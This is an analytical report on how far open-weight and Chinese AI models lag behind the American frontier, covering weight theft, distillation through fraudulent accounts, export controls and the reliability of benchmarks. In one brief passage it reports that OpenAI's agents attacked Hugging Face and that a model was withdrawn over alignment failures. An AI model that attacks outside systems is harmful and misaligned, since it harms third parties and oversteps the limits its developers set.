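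Nevo and colleagues concluded that no lab could yet reach level 5. A talk from about the same period, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years. That estimate is old, and the labs have tightened their security since, but they do not claim to be protected against a determined state. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but said they did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

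Labs have to design secure buildings and hardware years in advance, so they would need to start now to have the option of security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues for a national programme to get there sooner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which an attacker could compromise. It advocates government action, and most of its evidence comes from private interviews, so outsiders can't easily check how severe the weaknesses are.

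There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier lab's weights, but this is weak reassurance because a careful thief would leave few signs. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software between May 2022 and May 2023. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, Google did not detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He was working for his own start-up and one other Chinese company, with much less help than a state could give.

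### Why a stolen model does not close the gap for long

Stolen weights, like downloaded ones, don't show how to build a better model. To build one, the thief would need the training data, the code, the reinforcement learning tasks, and enough chips for both the experiments and the final run. The thief would also need to know what the lab had tried and abandoned. RAND's later work explains that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes it harder to guard than weights. It is also harder to steal in full. For example, Ding's files could help someone build a computing cluster but would not show them how to train a model like Gemini.

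Suppose a state's own models are 12 months behind, and the state and the frontier labs improve at the same steady rate. On 1 January the state steals the frontier model, and its lag falls to zero. If it can't improve that model, its lag grows to three months by April and six by July. By the end of December its own programme has caught up with the stolen model, and the lag is back to 12 months. The theft halves the state's average lag for the year but doesn't improve its ability to train models. A state that stole the latest frontier model every six months would never be more than six months behind, but each theft would have to succeed.

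The real decline would probably be slower. The thief could fine-tune the stolen model, as small groups do with Alibaba's weights, train other models on its outputs, and use it to do research. How much this would help depends on the chips available and on how much of the research the model can do. But the lab could discover the theft and fix the vulnerability, and software written for its systems may not run well elsewhere.

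### Could a government have a secret frontier model?

The lags above are all for models that somebody has tested or at least announced. Alex Stamos has suggested that China keeps very good models private. That is hard to refute directly, but a large training run needs chips, power and people. The table shows what runs of three sizes would require over 100 days. It assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

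| Size of run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon (rough estimate) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.2 megawatts |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 | 27 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |

These figures cover only the final run, and the experiments before it could make the total several times larger. Even so, a government could do the smallest run in one ordinary building, while the largest would need a site that uses as much electricity as a small city.

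Smuggling could supply the lower end. The Cipher Brief describes a Texas case in which a businessman admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. They could supply almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 100-day run, about twice what DeepSeek V4 Pro took. But American prosecutors found the scheme, and the government seized some of the hardware. A programme on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 27 such operations to go unnoticed, or a large share of the chips that China's companies already have. Taking those chips would presumably leave the companies with fewer for their public models.

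The staff of a secret government project would leave a weaker trace than one might expect. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, by Qian's count, so a few hundred people could be enough to stay within a year of the frontier. But they would have to be unusually good, and other researchers would notice if many well-known colleagues stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project for that reason in 1942.

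*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* lists other signs of hidden training, including building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use. Most of the registers it names are American, so the method would work much better on a secret programme in Virginia than on one in Guizhou. Satellites cover both places, but their images show a building and its cooling equipment, not what the chips inside are doing. A state that trained its model inside an Alibaba data centre would add no new building for satellites to find. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one layer of evidence, to be combined with others.

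The absence of traces is stronger evidence against a secret programme when observers would be more likely to detect one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such a programme exists. If observers would detect it 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. A secret site on the scale of Grok 4 is closer to the first case, and a run the size of K2 Horizon is closer to the second. The lack of evidence therefore counts heavily against a hidden programme at the American frontier, but hardly at all against one a year behind it, which a state could match anyway by downloading a model.

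Chinese officials have also behaved as if the best models were American. The reported request to Anthropic for access to Mythos is one example. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could find and "weaponize" software flaws, and cited Claude and GPT as examples, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A government with an equally good model might still do both, as cover or to study a rival, but it would have less need to.

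## What lets followers keep up, and what holds them back?

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute for GPT-5, and xAI about 86 times as much for Grok 4. Yet K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI and slightly higher than Grok 4. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and less than seven months after Grok 4.

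Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative, so these ratios could be well off. But the ratio looks similar for a pair of models with firmer estimates. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 tied with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index. Sonnet was three months older and took about eight times as much compute.

### How a tenth of the compute can be enough

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor g every year. If the leader's model took F operations to train, a developer could reach the same level t years later with F / gᵗ. A follower that can afford only 1/R of the leader's compute therefore matches that model when gᵗ = R, which gives

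t = ln R / ln g

The wait depends heavily on g, and estimates of g vary widely. The older standard figure is about 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates it at about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, puts the figure for catching up at 16 to 60.

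| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Source | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a sixtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 25 months | 45 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 27 months |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 18 months |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 12 months |

The leading Chinese companies train with roughly a tenth of the compute that the frontier labs use. Ai2 uses roughly a sixtieth, judging by Olmo 3 32B and the estimate for GPT-5. Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold each year, Ai2 could not match GPT-5 with a training run the size of Olmo 3 32B's until early 2027.

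The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, a guess of 4 by Amodei and another figure of 3 based on the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

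The Rosetta Stone paper assumes that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. It estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, since these share a training recipe, and gets an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the three Llama generations give quite different values of k, and the plausible range for this yearly factor runs from 1 to 50.

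MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the later stages that refine how a model reasons and handles particular tasks. It fitted a line through the most compute-efficient models of their time. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times in the compute needed to reach a given score was reasonable, though perhaps slightly high. Training for benchmarks would push such estimates up, because a model trained for a test needs less compute to reach the same score.

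Still, it makes sense that catching up is faster than progress at the frontier. A frontier lab is trying to reach a new level of capability and will accept some waste to get there first. A follower knows that the level is reachable, can avoid some dead ends, and only has to find a more efficient route. When Rosetta Stone tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, g rose from 6 to 9.

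*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while the improvements that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times as efficient. But it also found that the compute needed to reach more modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold.

The formula also gives the rate of efficiency improvement needed to explain the measured lags. Open-weight models take eight to ten months to catch up on private benchmarks. For a follower with a tenth of the compute to do that, g would have to be 16 to 32, which is within MIRI's range. It would have to be 100 for a lag of six months, and 1,000 for four months. Steady efficiency gains could therefore explain how the leading Chinese companies do on private tests, but probably not on public ones. Training for the public tests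 may account for some of the difference, and direct help from the leaders' models may account for more of it.

Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. No plausible trend would close the eightfold gap between R1 and Sonnet in three months, so DeepSeek probably used its compute more efficiently than Anthropic from the start. The "Secret Sauce" paper found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but uses it three times as efficiently, the leader's effective compute advantage falls from 10 times to 3.3 times, and the wait at g = 6 falls from 15 months to eight.

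The formula leaves out other things that could make the wait shorter or longer:

- The follower's budget may grow. DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the R1 update and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro 11 months later. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and its budget grows 2.5-fold a year, the wait at g = 6 falls from 15 months to ten.
- The leader also spent compute on experiments before its final run, and the follower may not have to repeat all of them.
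- Some methods may help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from growing compute, not from a steady stream of new ideas. A group like Ai2 that can't scale up might then miss part of the gain and wait longer than the table suggests.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. If data is the main driver, a follower's speed depends on where it can get good data, and one of the best sources is a stronger model.

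### Learning from the leaders' models

A model that learns to reason through trial and error fails often, and every failed attempt uses compute. Distillation avoids much of this computation. A developer gives a large set of problems to a stronger model, the "teacher", and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. The developer then trains a weaker model, the "student", to imitate them. The teacher can also write new problems or grade the student's work. Frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a developer distills a competitor's model against the competitor's rules.

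Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

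Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives much larger numbers, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. Because they cover different periods, the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
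| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

US officials made similar accusations. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September and said the practice went back to 2024. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's September report does not support his claim. It describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at the older Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

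Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's gains. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that they came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. An unnamed source in the same report said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. This suggests that distillation is a normal part of Moonshot's work, though it doesn't contradict the denial about K3. The other accused companies denied the claims or did not comment.

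Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. The practice therefore seems common, but how much it helps is much less clear.

### What distillation is worth

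Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no number. It has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress doesn't discredit them.

According to SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, which relays reporting by The Information, people inside DeepSeek estimated that their lag behind the best US models would grow to nine months, from three to six, if they could no longer distil at all. The nine-month forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* probably comes from the same estimate. It implies that distillation saves three to six months, which is compatible with ChinaTalk's figure of about seven months for everything China gains by following the United States closely. But the DeepSeek estimate reached the public through one unnamed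 source, and nobody has published the calculation behind it.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefits. In Anthropic's February report, MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet in June the two companies' best models scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, but the choice of questions and the skill of the training team probably also matter more than volume.

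The Decoder sees K3's uneven abilities as indirect evidence of distillation. K3 did well on general tests but badly at building attacks on software, and Anthropic blocks Claude from helping customers with advanced attacks. A model trained on the answers Claude is permitted to give would have this weakness. That explanation is reasonable, though other Chinese models have also been weak at abstract puzzles and unfamiliar programming tasks, which no safeguard blocks. A simpler possibility is that Chinese models do worse on anything their developers haven't specifically trained them for.

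Even a very large distillation campaign yields far less text than pre-training uses. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, just over 1% of the 22 trillion that MBZUAI used for most of its K2 Horizon models. So distillation can hardly replace pre-training, and its main use is in post-training.

Post-training now takes a much larger share of the leading labs' compute. Qian cites SemiAnalysis figures that put it at about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and on course for 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share was falling from 67% to 7%. These are shares of a growing total, so the labs may still use as much compute for pre-training as before. But the shift means that followers who distil can save on what has become the leaders' largest use of compute, while those who can't distil need more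 chips than the old comparisons of pre-training runs would suggest.

By late 2026 the leaders' defences seemed to be working. Employees of Chinese AI companies told The Information that getting the full reasoning of a leading American model had become almost impossible, according to SBS. One source told the Business Times that better safeguards were partly why GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next large model, was delayed.

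### Papers and people

Followers also learn from published research and from each other. When Chinese companies release a model's weights, every competitor can study its design. But papers spread only part of what a developer needs to know. The "Secret Sauce" paper credits shared improvements with a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, much less than the largest difference in efficiency between individual developers. If papers passed on everything useful, those differences should be smaller, although some may reflect different aims.

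Researchers who change employers can carry some of the rest. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent both returned to China from the United States. Qian argues that such cases are not typical. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much, and researchers there have less freedom to try their own ideas because chips are scarce.

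The low rate at which researchers return to China suggests that the country isn't catching up mainly by hiring people away from American labs. Those who do return could still bring important knowledge, since one experienced person can tell a team which approaches to skip. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so the movement of people has probably helped American labs more than Chinese ones.

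China's advantages in data and electricity are also weaker than they look. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so Chinese and American developers pre-train largely on the same material. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips it lacks.

### Chips at home and abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have still gained access to them by smuggling them or renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required overseas data centres to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. The department also began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore,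 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

The threshold is low for a leading developer. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 750 would take more than seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and K2.5 is small by the standards of the American labs.

Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). So the rule may be stricter or looser in practice than its wording suggests. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe.

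The rule will affect some followers more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the crackdown on distillation to slow intermediate releases soon, because those depend on post-training. He expects the limits on rented chips to slow flagship models, which need large pre-training runs.

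The reported delays fit this account. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the Business Times' sources said it could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, so its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and companies that want cheaper chips or looser rules may have reasons to stress the damage.

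A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose every Moonshot flagship is five months behind when it comes out, roughly as K3 was. With releases every six months, Moonshot's lag grows to 11 months before the next model arrives and averages eight. With releases every 12 months, it grows to 17 and averages 11. The lag of Chinese models as a group would grow by less, because smaller updates and other companies' models would come out between flagships.

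### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Chinese developers' main alternative to Nvidia chips is Huawei's Ascend chips, and early attempts to train on them went badly. DeepSeek had planned to release its R2 model in May 2025 and tried to train it on Ascend chips after Chinese officials urged it to. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that the attempt failed and delayed the release. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a successful training run either, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

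DeepSeek has since been moving its software to Huawei's system, and Zhipu is working with Huawei too. In November 2026 the head of MiniMax told staff the company would speed up its move to Huawei and Alibaba chips. The head of Alibaba said domestic chips would support all of the company's training.

Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at up to 2 petaFLOPS (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50, depending on the workload. By that measure, it would take about 18 to 25 Ascend chips to match one Rubin. The gap in memory speed is smaller, about fivefold, so the real ratio will vary with the task. Huawei could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but American restrictions prevent China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced production equipment.

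Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether China's domestic systems can run long training jobs reliably. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, while the move to domestic hardware makes Chinese companies less vulnerable to later restrictions.

### Do efficiency gains cancel out the controls?

Many people in Washington and Beijing have drawn the opposite lesson from the past few years. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead when the chip controls began. The lead then shrank to months as Chinese developers improved their algorithms and closely followed the American labs. Chinese companies still claim large efficiency gains. Zhipu, for example, says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

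Export controls did not stop Chinese companies from catching up. There is less evidence of what they could do without American chips, because they kept training on Nvidia hardware that they had bought, smuggled or rented. They could also learn from the outputs of American models, a point Just Security makes in arguing that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

Better methods also help both sides. If Zhipu's new design works, American labs can study the published model and apply the same ideas with ten times as much compute. Efficiency gains let a follower match older frontier models, but they don't change the ratio between the two compute budgets. By the formula, halving a follower's compute adds three months to its wait at g = 16 and almost five at g = 6. A company that lost nine-tenths of its compute would wait 10 to 15 months longer. Efficiency gains can eventually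 make up for lost chips, but the delay is large compared with a lag of six months.

The strongest evidence for the contrary view is that the lag has not grown much so far. DeepSeek's training runs became about 2.4 times larger in 11 months, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that difference is typical, the ratio between the size of leaders' and followers' training runs has been doubling every year, which should have lengthened the lag by a few months a year. But on broad sets of benchmarks, the lag has stayed roughly flat since 2024. Chinese developers must have made up the difference with better engineering, distillation or more training for the tests. If the crackdown on distillation holds through 2027, it should become easier to tell how much each contributed.

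## How uncertain is the estimate?

Most published lags for the best open-weight models lie between two and ten months. Part of that spread is real, since the same model can be close to the frontier in coding and most of a year behind on unfamiliar puzzles. The rest comes from measurement errors in both directions, the largest of which probably make the lag look shorter than it is.

### Models the public cannot use

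Published lags count from the day a lab releases a model, but the lab's own staff can use it earlier. Suppose the leader has a model in-house for L months before release and the follower has its model for M months. The lag between the two developers is then

true lag = published lag + L − M

If the leader and the follower each hold their models back for a month, the delays cancel out. The published estimate of the lag is too short only if the leader waits longer than the follower.

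Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason why its four-month estimate may be too low. Its May table included a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, AI Co-Mathematician, which was unreleased and had no score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, says that an early version was available for internal use from 24 February 2026. For the other models below, the estimates rest on less direct dates:

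| Model | Earliest date on record | Wider release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | early version in internal use from 24 February 2026 | none by late April; Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June | about three and a half months |
| GPT-5.6 | limited preview, late June | planned for "a couple of weeks" later | about two weeks (planned) |
| GPT-6 Astra | still in training in mid-July | 3 September, to selected organisations | at most five or six weeks after training |
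| GPT-6.1 Astra | due for release around October | withdrawn; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December | up to about two months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to partners | 13 October | 13 days |

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, but a competitor's release can shorten the public's wait for a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On PortBench, CAISI scored Mythos at 80% and GPT-5.5 at 78%. Mythos was clearly better at building attacks on known flaws, scoring 57% on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's 41%. For most of these skills, the public had a comparable model about two months after Anthropic's staff got theirs.

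The Astra estimate is based on a two-week pause in some of the model's training, which OpenAI imposed after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in mid-July. If that training then resumed, the finished model can't have existed before the end of July. Staff may have used earlier versions, but only after those versions passed the alignment evaluation that OpenAI now requires before internal use of models like Astra.

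Safety problems and government reviews have lengthened some of these intervals. OpenAI had to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 while officials approved customers one by one. Google's delays seem to come more from how it launches products. Two weeks after Argon's public release, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, but Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192* that nobody outside the company could use it yet.

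One to four months seems a reasonable guess for the time between a lab's serious internal use of a model and its general release in 2026. The best private model is probably only one or two months ahead of the best public one, because the labs often release similar models within weeks of each other.

Followers hold models back too, though the visible delays are short. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service 11 days before it planned to publish the weights. It had launched K3.1 by late October and published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Some Chinese models never get an open release, but the closed ones on sale haven't been far ahead of the open ones. On 20 April 2026, for example, Alibaba released a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2 on the ECI, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

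It is unknown how long Chinese companies use their models in-house before offering them to anyone, but they presumably need at least a few weeks for testing. Unreleased models therefore add perhaps zero to two months to the published lag. A strong secret Chinese model would reduce the lag, but there is no good evidence of one.

### Hosting, effort and luck

Testers who send private questions to an outside host may get a faulty copy of an open-weight model, which makes the lag look too long. Nobody seems to have measured how many months this adds to the estimate. It is unlikely to explain most of the lag, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still placed them six to eight months behind.

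The effort testers put into a model can matter much more. When CAISI left out Zhipu's recommended prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%. On tests where nearly every strong model scores above 95%, a drop of that size would make a model that looked level with the frontier look clearly behind.

The research firm Lyptus found an even larger effect in hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take experts 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take them 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimated that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, raising the token budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the whole lag.

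Much of this error disappears if both models get the same token budget. AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow hacking tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. The open-weight models matched the same closed models both times, so the error from AISI's light tuning for the open-weight models seems small compared with a lag of four to seven months.

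The estimate also errs in the other direction, understating the lag for people who can't rent a large cluster, because most tests use a model's full version on powerful hardware. On a Mozilla chart reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. In the same period, the best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader.

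Luck can affect the estimated lag because the estimate depends on the first model to pass a given score. If several equally good models take a test, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky. Suppose luck typically moves a model's score by three points either way, and a tester runs five equally good closed models but only two open-weight ones. On average, the best closed model will score about 3.5 points too high and the best open-weight model 1.7 points too high. On a test where the frontier gains 20 points a year, the 1.8-point difference adds about a month to the estimated lag.

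Testers tend to run more closed models, so this error usually lengthens the estimated lag. It should be smaller on an index such as the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's tie rule shortens the estimated lag, because it can count an open-weight model as level with a slightly better closed one.

### What tests miss

Saturated tests hide differences between models, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. On one of CAISI's mathematics sets, GLM-5.2 even outscored Mythos Preview, 97.8% to 95.0%.

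Averages over such tests have the same problem. Mozilla put the average gap between closed and open-weight models at 3.3 percentage points, down from 8.0 in January 2024, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. But Mozilla found that closed models still led in reasoning, in finding information in long documents and in complex agentic tasks.

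Even hard tests can become too easy for the leaders. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set AISI uses to measure hacking progress, so AISI could no longer say how long a task would have to be for them to fail it. This doesn't distort a backward-looking lag as long as the test still works well at the follower's level. But once followers also reach the top of the test, they will appear to have caught up with every closed model that got there before them.

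The gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger on real work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as writing short research reports and building data tools, with about the background information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models did best on well-defined jobs like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. Each model got only one try per task, so the results can't be used to estimate a lag in months, but they suggest that open-weight models are less dependable at work than on public tests.

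Finance is a counterexample. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, and that a Tencent model had come first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals. Success in one trade is weak evidence of success in others, especially when developers aim their models at that trade. Still, a company whose work resembles those tests might see almost no lag.

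Because tests are imperfect, the true lag on long or unusual tasks is probably a few months longer than the measured lag. On common tasks with many training examples, the two may be the same.

### Gaps that are still open

A backward-looking lag includes only the levels that followers have already reached. By late October, for example, GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, ahead of GPT-5.4, from March, but behind GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). No open-weight model had yet reached Mythos Preview's level, 6.5 months after Anthropic announced the model. The delay for that level will be longer than 6.5 months, but it can't be included in an average until an open-weight model reaches it.

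Leaving out gaps that haven't closed yet has little effect on the estimate's accuracy if the frontier advances steadily, because each new gap will probably last about as long as earlier ones. After a sudden jump, past gaps are less useful for predicting new ones, because a follower that quickly matched many small improvements may need much longer to match a large one.

Lags measured at release also leave out how much further a model falls behind afterward. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later.

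In Raschka's scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on 3 December and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Fable 5 had scored at least 323 in June, so the frontier had gained at most 45 points in the 177 days since then. At that pace, the remaining 31-point gap equals at least four months of progress, a month more than the backward-looking lag.

### When the frontier speeds up

A constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress gets faster. If the frontier gains 10 ECI points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 5 points. At 20 points a year, it trails by 10. Based on Epoch AI's original comparison of ECI with METR's time horizons, the leader could complete tasks twice as long as the follower's in the slower case and four times as long in the faster one.

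That example assumes the follower speeds up too. If it doesn't, the backward-looking lag underestimates how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. Suppose the frontier and the follower both gain 14 points a year and the follower is 7 points behind, which is a six-month lag by either measure. The frontier then speeds up to 20 points a year, and the follower stays at 14. A year later the gap is 13 points. The frontier passed the follower's level about eight months ago, but the follower needs about 11 more months to reach the frontier's current level.

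There is some evidence that progress has sped up. GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150 by definition, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scored 169 in October. That is almost 18 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since September 2024. At the higher rate, a six-month lag corresponds to 9 points instead of 7. But one strong model can raise the rate over such a short period, so this doesn't prove a lasting change.

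The evidence is stronger in hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. With a six-month lag, the leading models could complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the followers could at the older rate, and 2.4 times as long at the newer one. AISI says it can't tell whether their April results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

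Mozilla's analysis of METR's time horizons instead suggests that the lag is shrinking. It put the lag at 4.4 months and found that the horizon of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems unlikely, because the lag on broad sets of benchmarks has stayed about the same since 2024. Small differences between fitted curves probably shouldn't be given much weight.

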